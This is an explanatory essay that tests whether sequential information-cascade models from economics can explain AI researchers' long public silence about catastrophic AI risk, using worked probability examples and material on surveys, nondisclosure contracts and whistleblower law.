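# Limits of sequential cascade models as explanations of silence about AI risk

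## The cascade model and how it is applied to silence about AI risk

In an information cascade, a person's best choice is the same whatever their private evidence. A cascade can arise when people choose one after another and see earlier choices but not the evidence behind them. After a few matching choices, the record of those choices outweighs any one person's evidence, so each newcomer does best to copy. Two economics papers described this independently: Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992) and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992). Both showed that perfectly rational people can end up making the same wrong choice even when they collectively have enough information to make the right one.

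Some writers on artificial intelligence have used the cascade model, or something close to it, to explain how researchers form and express opinions about catastrophic risk. In surveys, many AI researchers say there is a real chance of catastrophe, but for years few of them said so in public unprompted. If each researcher took the others' calm as evidence that there was little to worry about, the field could have stayed quiet regardless of what its members privately knew. The strength of this explanation depends on how closely the researchers' situation resembles the one in the model.

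### What needs explaining

Here, silence means not saying in public that severe AI risk is a serious concern when one could, and speaking means saying so. A researcher who never mentions the risk is therefore silent, whether they think it negligible or worry about it constantly.

Publicly dismissing AI risk differs from staying silent about it, because dismissal tells listeners what the speaker thinks. In 2015, for example, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about AI risk to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #5*. The cascade explanation is about what others guess a person thinks when that person says nothing.

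The gap between private estimates and public talk was plain by the end of the 2010s. Grace (2021), writing for the research group AI Impacts, noted that the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance that the technology would destroy the world or do something equally bad. She also described people making an effort to distance themselves from AI forecasters with a reputation for overexcitement. Some eminent AI researchers did speak publicly, and the blogger Scott Alexander compiled a list of those who had made strong statements about a near-term singularity or extreme risk from superintelligent AI. According to the Future of Life Institute's *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, he included only full professors with highly cited work and well-respected industry scientists.

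Much of the silence ended in 2023. That March, more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped lay the foundations of today's AI, then retired from Google to speak more freely, according to Fortune (2023). On May 30, more than 350 people, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as Goudarzi (2023) reported. By September 2026, the head of an alignment team at Anthropic was openly putting the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent, as quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The cascade explanation therefore applies mainly to the past, especially the 2010s.

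The gap may also be narrower than the 5 percent figure makes it look. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Existential threat was not their main worry, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. Some of the silence may simply reflect that people can answer 5 percent when a survey asks for a number and still talk about something else when unprompted.

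### The model, person by person

The simplest version of the model is in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of three decades of research that refines the example from 1992. The model's two actions are "adopt" and "reject", which here correspond to speaking about AI risk and staying silent.

Suppose that severe AI risk either is or is not a serious concern, and that both possibilities are equally likely at the outset. Researchers choose in a fixed order whether to speak or stay silent. Each has a private signal, a piece of evidence nobody else can see, which points to the truth with probability 0.7. The signals are independent given the truth. Everyone wants only to be right, which means speaking if the risk is serious and staying silent if it is not, and the two possible mistakes are equally bad. Each researcher sees all earlier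 choices but none of the earlier signals, and follows their own signal if the evidence balances exactly. Everyone knows all of these rules.

Ann goes first and has only her own signal. If it points to serious risk, she puts the probability of serious risk at 70 percent and speaks. Otherwise she stays silent, so anyone watching can infer her signal from her choice.

Suppose Ann stays silent. Bob then knows that her signal pointed away from serious risk. If his does too, he stays silent. If his points toward serious risk, the two signals cancel, he again puts the chance of serious risk at 50 percent, and he speaks under the tie rule. Bob's choice therefore reveals his signal as well.

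If Bob also stays silent, Carol can infer two signals against serious risk. The chance of two such signals is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 if the risk is not serious and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 if it is. Before she considers her own evidence, the probability that the risk is not serious is therefore 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 84 percent. This figure is the social belief, meaning the probability an outsider would assign after seeing only what earlier people did.

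If Carol's own signal points toward serious risk, the two weights become 0.49 × 0.3 = 0.147 for "not serious" and 0.09 × 0.7 = 0.063 for "serious", which gives a 70 percent probability that the risk is not serious. She therefore stays silent, as she would have with the opposite signal. She is in a cascade because her own evidence makes no difference to what she does.

| What Ann and Bob did | Carol's own signal | Probability that the risk is serious | Carol's choice |
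|---|---|---|---|
| Both spoke | Serious | 93% | Speaks |
| Both spoke | Not serious | 70% | Speaks |
| One spoke, one stayed silent | Serious | 70% | Speaks |
| One spoke, one stayed silent | Not serious | 30% | Stays silent |
| Both stayed silent | Serious | 30% | Stays silent |
| Both stayed silent | Not serious | 7% | Stays silent |

Dan, who comes next, knows that Carol would have stayed silent whatever her own evidence suggested, so he learns nothing from her silence. He is in the same position she was, so he also stays silent, as does everyone after him. If a thousand researchers stayed silent this way, their silence would reflect the evidence of only two.

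If Ann and Bob make opposite choices, their signals cancel and Carol relies only on her own signal, as Ann did. Each new pair has a 58 percent chance of making the same choice and starting a cascade. After ten people, the chance that no cascade has begun is about 1 percent. On average, only three or four people act on their own signals before a cascade begins.

The group settles on the right answer 84 percent of the time, the same figure as before. Mixed pairs only restart the process, so the outcome depends on the matching pairs, which are both right with probability 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.09. Carol gains by copying, since alone she would be right 70 percent of the time. But the group does much worse than it would by pooling its signals. If 101 such people did that and went with the majority, they would be right more than 99.99 percent of the time.

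The 84 percent figure depends on the rule for ties. In the 1992 paper by Bikhchandani and colleagues, a person whose evidence is evenly balanced flips a coin. Bob therefore sometimes copies Ann even though his signal disagrees with hers, so a cascade may rest on one real signal instead of two. With a signal precision of 0.7, the chance of a correct cascade drops to about 75 percent.

In Banerjee's starker example, a hundred people choose in turn between two neighboring restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out thinking there is a 51 percent chance that A is better and a 49 percent chance that B is. Ninety-nine of them have private signals favoring B, but the one whose signal favors A happens to choose first and goes to A. The second person's signal cancels the first person's, so she falls back on the slight initial lean toward A and goes there too, as does everyone after her. Banerjee traces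 the problem to the second person's choice, which is sensible for her but hides her signal from the other ninety-eight. They would have gone to B if she had followed her own signal.

If researchers in the speaking-and-silence example begin at 51 percent for "not serious", one silent person is enough to start a cascade of silence, while a cascade of speaking still takes two people in agreement. If the risk is in fact serious, the chance that the field locks into silence rises from 16 percent to 38 percent. A field that considers alarm only slightly less plausible than calm would therefore be much more prone to mistaken silence than to mistaken alarm.

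### Herds, cascades and fragility

A herd forms when everyone from some point on acts alike. Cascades produce herds in the simple model, and writers often use the two words interchangeably, but either can occur without the other. If people could see one another's signals as well as their choices, evidence would accumulate until everyone knew the answer and acted alike. This would be a herd without a cascade, because each person's signal would still add to the shared evidence. In richer models, one person can also be in a cascade, acting regardless of their own signal, while the next person is not.

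The distinction matters for AI researchers because an observer can see at most a herd. A hundred silent researchers might privately hold evidence of danger and have set it aside, or they might have investigated and found little to fear. Only the first case is a cascade, and telling the two apart requires information about what the researchers privately believed.

Cascades are also fragile, unlike most other sources of conformity. Once a cascade starts, further imitators do not strengthen the social belief. In the example above, suppose a public report pointing to serious risk appears after a long run of silence and is as reliable as one person's private signal. It offsets one of the two inferred signals behind the cascade. The next researcher whose own signal points to serious risk then has evenly balanced evidence, follows that signal, and speaks. Under the coin-flip rule, even a less reliable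 report, right 57 percent of the time, would be enough. An unusually well-informed latecomer can have the same effect. In this example, someone whose private signal is right nine times in ten would follow it no matter how many predecessors had stayed silent.

Bikhchandani and colleagues argued in 1992 that uniformity produced by punishing deviants or by a preference for conformity becomes harder to break as more people join, whereas a cascade remains easy to break however long it lasts. This makes the cascade explanation partly testable. Under the model, modest news should be able to end even a long silence, so if a silence outlasts a good deal of strong public evidence, something else must be sustaining it.

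### The argument about AI researchers

Applied to silence about AI risk, the reasoning has four premises:

1. AI researchers choose whether to speak in sequence, one after another.
2. Each researcher sees the choices of those who came before, and sees silence as a choice just as clearly as speech.
3. Each holds a private signal about the risk that is independent of other people's signals, given the truth, and too limited to settle the question alone.
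4. Each cares only about being right, so nobody has a reason to hide a signal. The signals stay hidden only because others see a bare choice between speaking and silence.

Therefore silence can persist even when the evidence researchers hold, if they pooled it, would favor speaking.

The conclusion is about what can happen, and it depends on each of the premises it follows from. If the risk were serious and a hundred researchers chose at the same time, without seeing one another's choices, about seventy would speak. If Carol could not tell whether Ann and Bob had considered the matter at all, she could learn little from their silence. If everyone's evidence came from the same few articles, they would have no separate private knowledge for a cascade to leave unused. If researchers kept quiet to protect their careers, their silence would have a cause that the simple model leaves out.

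That last premise gives the argument much of its appeal, because the argument does not require cowardice, censorship or self-deception. A field of honest people, each doing their best with what they can see, could still fail to raise an alarm that their combined knowledge justified. The premise is also demanding, and Bikhchandani and colleagues treated it that way. When they chose real-world illustrations of the model in 1992, they looked for cases in which people acted in sequence, combined private information with what they saw others do, and learned more from others' actions than from their talk. They also looked for an absence of sanctions that might enforce uniformity. In one illustration, a journal referee who cannot judge a paper perfectly learns that two other journals have already rejected it, and leans toward rejection whatever his own reading suggests.

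### Who has applied it to AI

The cascade model has been applied to silence about AI risk only informally. The writers who come closest to applying it do not specify the order in which people choose or how precise their signals are, and several of them describe a related mechanism rather than a cascade.

Grace's 2021 essay comes closest to describing a cascade of silence. She was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI catastrophe and had likened society's reaction to AI to people sitting quietly in a room filling with smoke. As she reconstructs his account, people underreact to a danger when others are watching because they do not want to look scared. Each then takes the others' underreaction as a sign of safety and underreacts further. Carol makes the same inference from other people's inaction, but the simple model does not include the wish not to look scared, since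 nobody in it cares how they appear. Grace tentatively accepted that this process exists but doubted that it stops groups from acting. She expected concern to ratchet up more slowly than it should, with each person who leaves the room making it easier for the next to follow.

Others have worried about copying among people who already talk about AI risk a great deal. The forum post *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* concerns forecasts of when very advanced AI will arrive. It suggests that people may be treating one another's forecasts as independent when all of them might trace back to the same ten or so people, which would make the community far too sure of itself. This resembles a cascade, but the model rules out the error involved, which is counting the same opinions many times after losing track of where they came from. Carol's successors know that her choice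 carries no information, so they do not count it.

Deference can also spread alarm. The post *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* discusses an essay by Yudkowsky saying that humanity is virtually certain to die soon. According to the post, the essay contained little argument and was influential because readers were used to giving his views weight. Something similar happens in the 1992 model when the person with the most accurate signal chooses first. Everyone else follows, and the group ends up with one person's judgment.

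The most explicit use of the term also concerns alarm. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", and his post drew more than 100 million views within days. A very similar resignation post from OpenAI's Jan Leike in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, offered cascades as part of the explanation, along with a public already turning against data centers. He drew on the information cascade and on a related idea from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, the availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep repeating it. He pointed out that either kind of cascade can amplify a true warning as readily as a false one. His evidence for a cascade in the strict sense is thin, because a view count measures attention and does not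 show that anyone set aside a private judgment in order to agree.

The simple model does support his broader point, because it treats speaking and silence symmetrically. Suppose two of four researchers have signals pointing toward serious risk and the other two have signals pointing away. With the same evidence, everyone speaks if the two worried researchers choose first, and everyone stays silent if they choose last.

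Showing that silence was a cascade would therefore not show that it was a mistake. Under the rules of the worked example, someone who knew only that the field had fallen into a cascade of silence should still think it 84 percent likely that silence was correct, or about 71 percent likely if researchers had started with Banerjee's slight lean. But a cascade makes the silence much weaker evidence. If a thousand researchers had each weighed the evidence and independently chosen silence, their agreement would show overwhelmingly that the risk was small, whereas the silence of a thousand researchers in a cascade is worth only as much as one or two independent judgments.

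## Whether researchers choose in sequence

In the worked example, Ann, Bob and Carol each choose once, in a fixed order, and cannot revisit their choices. AI researchers have no assigned turn to speak about AI risk. Hundreds of them start jobs, give talks and answer journalists in the same month, so many choose at once without seeing what the others choose. A researcher who has stayed silent can reconsider and speak up at any time, but one who has publicly warned of catastrophe will find the warning hard to take back.

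The simple model depends on people choosing in a fixed order, since they could not copy one another if they all chose at once. *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (2017) suggests that sequential models fit best where people's decisions are well spread out in time and hard to modify, as when successive generations of medieval doctors chose treatments. A public warning is hard to modify, but the model is meant to explain silence, which a researcher can end later by speaking.

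The best reply is that economists stopped requiring a fixed order long ago. In models with endogenous timing, people choose when to act as well as what to do, and cascades can still occur. Wagner (2018), in *Who goes first?*, calls an imposed sequence "not an essential requirement". Bikhchandani and colleagues write in their survey that endogenous timing "only strengthens the key punchlines" of the simple model. Whether this helps explain silence about AI risk depends on which option in these models corresponds to silence.

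### When people choose their moment

In *Strategic Delay and the Onset of Investment Cascades*, Zhang (1997) models people who can each commit to one of two projects or wait. They can't reverse a commitment, and waiting lowers their payoff. Their signals differ in accuracy, and each person knows only how accurate their own signal is.

Suppose four researchers have signals that are right 80, 70, 65 and 60 percent of the time. The more accurate a researcher's signal, the less they gain by watching others. Each researcher therefore limits how long they will wait for someone else to act, and the one with the most accurate signal sets the shortest limit. As time passes and nobody acts, everyone infers that nobody in the group is extremely well informed.

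The 80 percent researcher reaches her limit first and commits. The others can tell from her choice which way her signal points, and from its timing how accurate it is. If the 70 percent researcher's signal points the other way, her signal gives odds of 4 to 1 for her view and his gives 7 to 3 for his own. Together they leave a 63 percent chance that she is right, so he follows her. He would also have followed her if their signals had agreed, so the others learn nothing from his move. They have no reason to wait longer, and everyone commits at once.

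Bikhchandani and colleagues call cascades of this kind "explosive". The whole group is right 80 percent of the time, whether it has four members or four thousand, because everyone relies on one person's signal. In the fixed queue with equally accurate signals, a cascade depends on at least two people's signals. In that respect, free timing wastes more information than the fixed queue.

In *Strategic delay and information cascades*, Cartwright (2015) corrected part of Zhang's argument by showing that the cascade occurs only if the cost of investing is fairly extreme. People still delay strategically in his revised version. The number of people needed to start the rush can also vary. In Grenadier's 1999 model, which Bikhchandani and colleagues describe, it takes two well-informed investors with favorable signals.

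The larger difficulty is that Zhang's cascade begins only when somebody acts. If the two permanent choices are publicly warning about AI and publicly dismissing the danger, silence is the period before anyone has done either, and a cascade would end it. The silent researchers are not yet copying anybody. Each still has private evidence and would act on it if everyone else kept waiting. A long silence means that nobody is very sure, but others cannot tell from it which way the evidence points.

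### When silence is a way of waiting

Chamley and Gale's *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment* (1994) is a better match. Some members of a group receive a private opportunity to invest, and their only choice is whether to invest now, irreversibly, or keep waiting. More members receive an opportunity when conditions are good, so having one is encouraging news about the returns. For AI risk, the opportunity is a piece of worrying evidence, and investing is speaking. People without such evidence never speak in this model.

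If every worried researcher planned to speak immediately, the number who spoke would reveal the truth, so each would prefer to wait one round and see it. But if they all planned to wait, there would be nothing to see, and each would do better to speak now. In equilibrium, each speaks with some probability between zero and one, set so that speaking and waiting are equally attractive. Lecture notes on the model from Ohio State University also describe what happens at the extremes. Once people are pessimistic enough about acting, nobody ever acts again, and once they are optimistic enough, everyone acts immediately.

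A numerical case based on the two-state example in those notes shows how strong the effect can be. In it, a field has 1,000 researchers, of whom 70 percent hold worrying evidence if the risk is serious and 30 percent do if it is not. Speaking brings a gain of 0.4 if the risk is serious and a loss of 0.6 if it is not, so it is worthwhile only when the probability of serious risk is above 60 percent. Any gain shrinks by a tenth with each round of waiting.

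A worried researcher begins with a 70 percent estimate that the risk is serious, and would speak if there were no other researchers. With 999 others to watch, each worried researcher has only about a 0.13 percent chance of speaking in the first round. If the risk is in fact serious, about one of the 700 worried researchers speaks on average, and there is a 39 percent chance that none does. After a silent first round, each worried researcher's estimate drops to about 58 percent, just under the level at which speaking is worthwhile. From then on nobody speaks, although 700 people still think serious risk is more likely than not. This is a cascade of silence in the strict sense, because researchers with and without worrying evidence now behave identically.

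A larger field would not make complete silence less likely. With 10,000 researchers, each would speak about a tenth as often, so the chance of complete silence would still be about 39 percent. If somebody does speak in the first round, the process continues. In very large groups, according to the Ohio State notes, a phase of negligible activity ends in either a surge or a collapse. When people are also very patient, a mistaken surge becomes almost impossible, but a mistaken collapse can still happen. The model is therefore biased toward inaction in a way that the fixed queue is not. Waiting also cancels out the benefit of watching others, so on average people do no better than if they could not see anyone else's choice.

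People do wait like this in the laboratory. Çelen and Hyndman (2012), in *An experiment of social learning with endogenous timing*, gave pairs of subjects three stages in which to choose between a safe option they could later abandon and a risky one they could not. Subjects delayed to learn from their partner, especially when their own evidence gave little support to the risky option, and the results were often inefficient. A pair of subjects differs greatly from a research field, but these subjects evidently responded to the incentive to let someone else go first.

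Other models give less support to the claim that free timing only strengthens the results. Bikhchandani and colleagues themselves report that a 2004 model by Chamley does not favor inaction. In that model everyone can act and receives direct evidence, which describes AI researchers better than the 1994 assumption that only some people can act. Hauser, Murto and Välimäki (2023), in *Social Learning with Endogenous Timing*, challenge the claim more directly. They found that the same game can end with everybody rushing after the first mover, as in Zhang's model, but it can also unfold differently. People may act in occasional waves, some of which die out, until nearly everyone settles on the correct action. They argue that earlier work understated how much free timing can help a group learn, though the learning may be slow.

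The outcome also depends on who observes whom. *Network and timing effects in social learning* (Hann-Caruthers, Pan and Tamuz, 2024) studies a choice between taking one costly, irreversible action and postponing it, which is very close to the choice between speaking and staying silent. Patient people arranged in a line did not settle on the best action, but people in certain branching networks did. *Strategic Delay and Coordination Efficiency in Global Games* (2026) shows that, under some conditions, delay can raise the number who act when acting is safer in company, because people unwilling to go first can join later.

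So a cascade of silence can occur even when people don't choose in a preset order, but only in some of the models. One can also occur in a 2017 model by Wang, in which people create their own order by waiting for different lengths of time. Once a cascade starts, those still waiting either invest or wait forever. But people must somehow agree on who will wait how long, and AI researchers had no obvious way to do that.

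### Students who watch their seniors

Another reply is that order matters, but researchers do choose in a rough order. Students spend years around senior researchers before they take a public position, so each cohort chooses after seeing what the previous one did. Dasaratha and He (2019), in *Aggregative Efficiency of Bayesian Learning in Networks*, analyzed groups of this kind and used universities as one of their examples. They made learning easier than in the simple model by assuming that each person's action reveals exactly how confident they are.

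Even so, later generations add very little. When everyone in a generation sees the same number of predecessors and every pair has the same number of predecessors in common, each new generation eventually contributes no more than two people's worth of evidence, however large it is. This happens because observers cannot see who influenced the people they observe. If a student's professors all learned from one retired teacher, the student cannot tell how much of their agreement comes from their own evidence and how much from the teacher's. Dasaratha and He calculate that watching any number of such professors is less informative than seeing four independent signals.

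This supports the idea that a whole field's opinion can rest on few judgments, but it does not explain how the field would come to be wrong. The founding generation has nobody to copy. If it is large, its members' choices reveal much independent evidence, and the students who come next will probably get the answer right. For mistaken silence to pass down through cohorts, the founding group must have been small, or everyone must have followed a few people. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe the second possibility as a "royal family" network, in which everybody watches a small group that does not watch them back. If the royal family receives misleading evidence, everyone else can make the same mistake. A handful of eminent professors could have had that influence in AI, but anyone making the cohort argument would need evidence that they did.

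Through supervision, students also learn more about their seniors' views than public behavior shows. Dasaratha and He found that when seniors share their private evidence with newcomers, the loss of information almost disappears. A supervisor who worries about AI and says so over lunch breaks the cascade for that student, even if neither of them speaks in public. The cohort reply therefore holds only where worried supervisors also keep quiet in private.

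### Choosing again with new evidence

The cascade explanation can survive repeated choice, even though a researcher who copied others in 2012 had many later chances to change course. *Rational Groupthink* (Harel, Mossel and colleagues, 2014) models a group in which everyone receives new private evidence in every period, chooses an action, and then sees what everyone else chose. A wrong consensus that forms early can last a long time, because each person treats the others' continued agreement as evidence and sticks with the group, even after everyone's private evidence has come to favor the correct action. When the private evidence is normally distributed, a group of any size eventually learns more slowly than four people who share their evidence with one another.

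*Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion for large groups whose members see only their neighbors, and explains why. If people learned quickly from one another, what they saw others do would soon outweigh their own evidence. Their actions would then stop reflecting their own evidence, so others could learn nothing new by watching them.

The cascade explanation requires a field of people who are privately worried but all keep quiet, which would take a very unlikely run of signals in the fixed queue. But this kind of groupthink is temporary, because private evidence accumulates until someone departs from the consensus. It also has to start from a wrong consensus, which is unlikely in a field of hundreds whose first choices are independent, unless each person knows very little. People in this model can also switch back and forth freely, whereas a researcher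 cannot easily withdraw a warning.

Public evidence breaks a cascade more easily than private evidence does, especially when people can choose again. In the fixed queue, a public report as reliable as one private signal lets only the next person follow their own evidence, but if everyone can choose again, it lets them all do so at once. With 1,000 researchers and a serious risk, about 700 would have reason to speak the same day. They might still wait to see what the others do, as in Chamley and Gale's model, but weak public evidence can undo the collapse in that model too. In the numerical case above, a public report that is right only 53 percent of the time would raise worried researchers' confidence that the risk is serious from 58 percent to just over 60, which would reopen the question of whether to speak.

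However, a cascade in Chamley and Gale's model cannot reverse without an outside shock. Later notes from Ohio State University contrast this with a 1998 model by Moscarini, Ottaviani and Smith, in which the right answer changes over time and cascades eventually reverse. The 1998 model may fit AI risk better, since the systems people were judging in 2012 were very different from those of 2022. Either way, a decade with plenty of public news about AI should have given a cascade of silence many chances to break.

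### Predictions without the queue

The fixed order is dispensable, so pointing out that researchers never stood in line does not refute the cascade explanation. But dropping the order changes what the explanation predicts. The fixed queue has no waiting in it, and its cascades start after a few people have chosen. The timing models make claims that surveys and dated public statements can check:

1. The silence should be long and its end abrupt, with many people speaking within weeks or months of one another after years of very little.
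2. In Zhang's version, a single person whom others regard as better informed than themselves should set off the burst. If someone of that standing spoke earlier and few followed, this counts against the model.
3. Many of those who join the burst should have no new evidence of their own. Their private concern should jump when the first person speaks, instead of having been high for years.
4. If the silence was a collapse of the kind Chamley and Gale describe, many researchers should have been worried beforehand but not quite enough to speak. Modest public news should have produced small flurries of speech, some of which died out.

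The third and fourth predictions differ, so anonymous surveys from before the burst could help decide between them. The length of the silence is also informative. Nica (2011), in *Herding with endogeneous timing of decision*, notes that investment in Chamley and Gale's model ends within as many rounds as there are people, and almost at once if people can react quickly. Researchers can learn of a colleague's public warning within a day, so years of silence would fit an early collapse better than a long period in which everyone was still deciding.

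A burst of people speaking out would be weak evidence by itself that researchers choose in sequence, because a striking public event can lead many people to speak at the same time without copying each other. The order of events has to show that people responded to the first speaker rather than to the same news the first speaker had just seen.

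## Whether silence can be observed as a choice

Carol copies Ann and Bob because she knows that both considered speaking and decided against it. AI researchers seldom know this about one another. Washenko (2026) reported in *AI company employees petition US government for regulation* that about a thousand employees of AI companies signed a public letter in July 2026 asking the US government for regulation. Readers could see how many people had signed, but not how many had read the letter and declined or how many had never come across it.

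The cascade argument's second premise, that a choice to stay silent is as visible as a choice to speak, fits silence about AI risk badly. *Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information*, by Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck, describes the same problem with petitions, and with doctors who can look up how many colleagues have prescribed a new drug but not how many considered it and stayed with the old one. Even the 1992 paper's example of a journal referee who knows that two other journals have rejected the manuscript is unusual. Referees usually don't learn about earlier rejections because only publications are visible, as Herrera and Hörner (2012) point out in *Biased Social Learning*.

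### What one researcher's silence may mean

A researcher who has said nothing in public about severe AI risk may be in any of these positions:

- She has weighed the evidence and thinks the risk is small.
- She has weighed it and cannot make up her mind.
- She has never given the question serious thought.
- She is worried but afraid of what speaking would cost her.
- She is worried but has signed a contract that keeps her from saying so.

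In the simple model, silence is always a choice, so Ann's silence shows that her evidence pointed away from serious risk, and it shifts the odds by 7 to 3. Suppose instead that only one researcher in ten ever considers the question, and the other nine stay silent whatever the truth is. The chance that a given researcher is silent is then 93 percent if the risk is serious and 97 percent if it is not, so her silence is almost no evidence. The percentages are the same if everyone considers the question but fear or a contract stops nine out of ten worried researchers from speaking.

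Many silences can add up to strong evidence even when each one is weak. Carol needed two silent predecessors before she set her own evidence aside, and with these percentages she would need 21. A field of thousands of people can easily have 21 quiet members, so the ambiguity of silence does not by itself rule out a cascade.

But Carol has to know roughly what share of her colleagues would have spoken if they had been worried. Suppose she thinks half of them have considered the question and would say what they concluded, but the true figure is one in a hundred. She will then ignore her own evidence after four colleagues say nothing, although it should take more than 200. Researchers in the 2010s had little to base such an estimate on.

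### Silence under contract

Contracts are the easiest of these causes to document. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage the company, which put at risk nearly $2 million of equity he had already earned. The company backed down after press coverage, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter complaining that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns".

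Until the terms of their contracts became public, an outsider might reasonably have taken the silence of former OpenAI employees as reassurance from unusually well-informed people. Afterward, their silence was much less reassuring. But the contracts bound only people who had worked at the company, so they cannot explain why university researchers said little during the 2010s.

Employees may also hold back without having signed anything of the kind. Fortune (2024) reported that Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most tasks. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying that they had mishandled sensitive information, which all three dispute. Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, writes in the commentary *The White House wants AI companies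 to police themselves* that one of the three says he learned the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. Whichever account is right, colleagues who heard about the firings had a new reason for caution, unrelated to how large they thought the risk was.

American law offered such people limited protection in 2026. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger rules, explain that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees. Protections for private-sector workers mostly apply to reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, and a dangerous AI system may not break any law. California's SB 53 protects safety disclosures, but only those about risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments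 also narrowed who qualifies.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in Congress, would protect employees who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to national security or public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. Senator Chuck Grassley's office, which is promoting the bill, argues that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements deter people from taking concerns to the federal government. The bill went to a Senate committee in May 2025, and an unofficial tracker, Legisletter's *S. 1792*, shows no later action. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Even a strong law might leave colleagues unaware of warnings, because an employee who warns a regulator in confidence still appears silent to the rest of the field.

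### Why a hidden choice resists a cascade

Guarino, Harmgart and Huck (2011), in *Aggregate information cascades*, modeled a group in which only one of two actions is visible. People choose once each, in a random order, and nobody knows their own place in it. Before choosing, they learn only how many others have already taken the visible action. In equilibrium, a cascade can form on the visible action but never on the hidden one. If speaking up about AI risk is the visible action, a cascade in this model could lead people to raise alarm but not to stay silent.

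Suppose worried researchers always stayed silent when nobody had spoken. Then nobody would ever speak, whether or not the risk was serious, so the silence would carry no information. A worried researcher would have only her own evidence, which implies a 70 percent probability of serious risk, so she should speak. A cascade of silence therefore cannot start when nobody has spoken. It cannot start after one or two people have spoken either, because hearing from them never makes the danger look less likely than hearing from nobody.

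Cavatorta and colleagues proved that a researcher who sees no speakers does best to follow her own signal whatever the others are doing, so she doesn't need to assume they are rational. If many of them are hiding worrying evidence, the lack of speakers is less reassuring, and she has more reason to speak.

Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol are now in a random order that none of them knows. Carol has worrying evidence and has heard nobody speak. She may be first, second after one person with reassuring evidence, or third after two such people. The relative weights of these three cases are 1, 0.3 and 0.09 if the risk is serious, for a total of 1.39, and 1, 0.7 and 0.49 if it is not, for a total of 2.19. The lack of speakers therefore counts against serious risk by 2.19 to 1.39, but Carol's own evidence counts in favor by 7 to 3. The combined odds are 1.48 to 1 that the risk is serious, or about 60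 percent, so she speaks. In the original queue, where she knew that Ann and Bob had both held back, the same evidence left her at 30 percent.

For a group of n researchers, the odds in Carol's position are

(1 − 0.3ⁿ) / (1 − 0.7ⁿ).

The numerator is the chance that at least one of the n researchers has worrying evidence if the risk is serious, and the denominator is the same chance if it is not. A large group almost certainly includes such a researcher, and therefore a first speaker, in both cases, because 30 percent of its members have misleading evidence even when the risk is not serious. Someone in a large group who finds that she would be the first to speak therefore learns almost nothing about the risk. The odds fall to 1.03 in a group of 10 and 1.001 in a group of 19.

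A cascade of speaking can still form. In a group of three, a researcher with reassuring evidence should speak anyway once the other two have spoken. The threshold is four speakers in a group of 10 and seven in a group of 19. In the two larger groups, the theory predicts that people will take the visible action 59 percent of the time, even though the two possibilities are equally likely and the signals are symmetric. A field that matched these assumptions would tend toward too much alarm, whereas the cascade explanation is meant to account for silence.

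### Adding a small cost of speaking

With odds so close to even, a worried researcher in a large group has almost nothing to gain by speaking, and a slight inconvenience could keep her silent. Cavatorta and colleagues attach no penalty to either action, but one is easy to add to their model. If being right is worth 1 and being wrong 0, the penalty for speaking can be set as a fraction of 1 that applies whether or not the speaker is right. The table gives the penalty at which a worried researcher would stop being the first to speak if all the others still followed their signals.

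| Researchers in the group | Odds that the risk is serious | Probability | Cost that tips her into silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.48 to 1 | 59.7% | 19% of the value of being right |
| 10 | 1.03 to 1 | 50.7% | 1.4% |
| 19 | 1.001 to 1 | 50.03% | 0.06% |

In a group of 19, the time it takes to write a letter to a newspaper might be enough to keep a worried researcher quiet. The whole group would not necessarily fall silent, because the others would also have to spend that time to speak and would not all go on following their signals. If this kept every worried researcher quiet, the lack of speakers would again carry no information. Each would be back at 70 percent confidence, where speaking is worth up to 40 percent of the value of being right.

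The equilibrium therefore has to be recalculated. When the cost is too high for everyone to follow their signals but below 40 percent, each worried researcher who has heard nobody speak will speak with a probability x that makes speaking and silence equally attractive. The odds become (1 − (1 − 0.7x)ⁿ) / (1 − (1 − 0.3x)ⁿ), and x is the value at which these odds just cover the cost. The results for a field of 1,000 researchers are as follows.

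| Cost of speaking | Chance that a worried researcher who has heard nobody speak does so | Chance that nobody ever speaks although the risk is serious |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | Practically zero |
| 5% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 2% |
| 20% | 0.3% | 13% |
| 30% | 0.1% | 41% |
| 40% or more | 0% | 100% |

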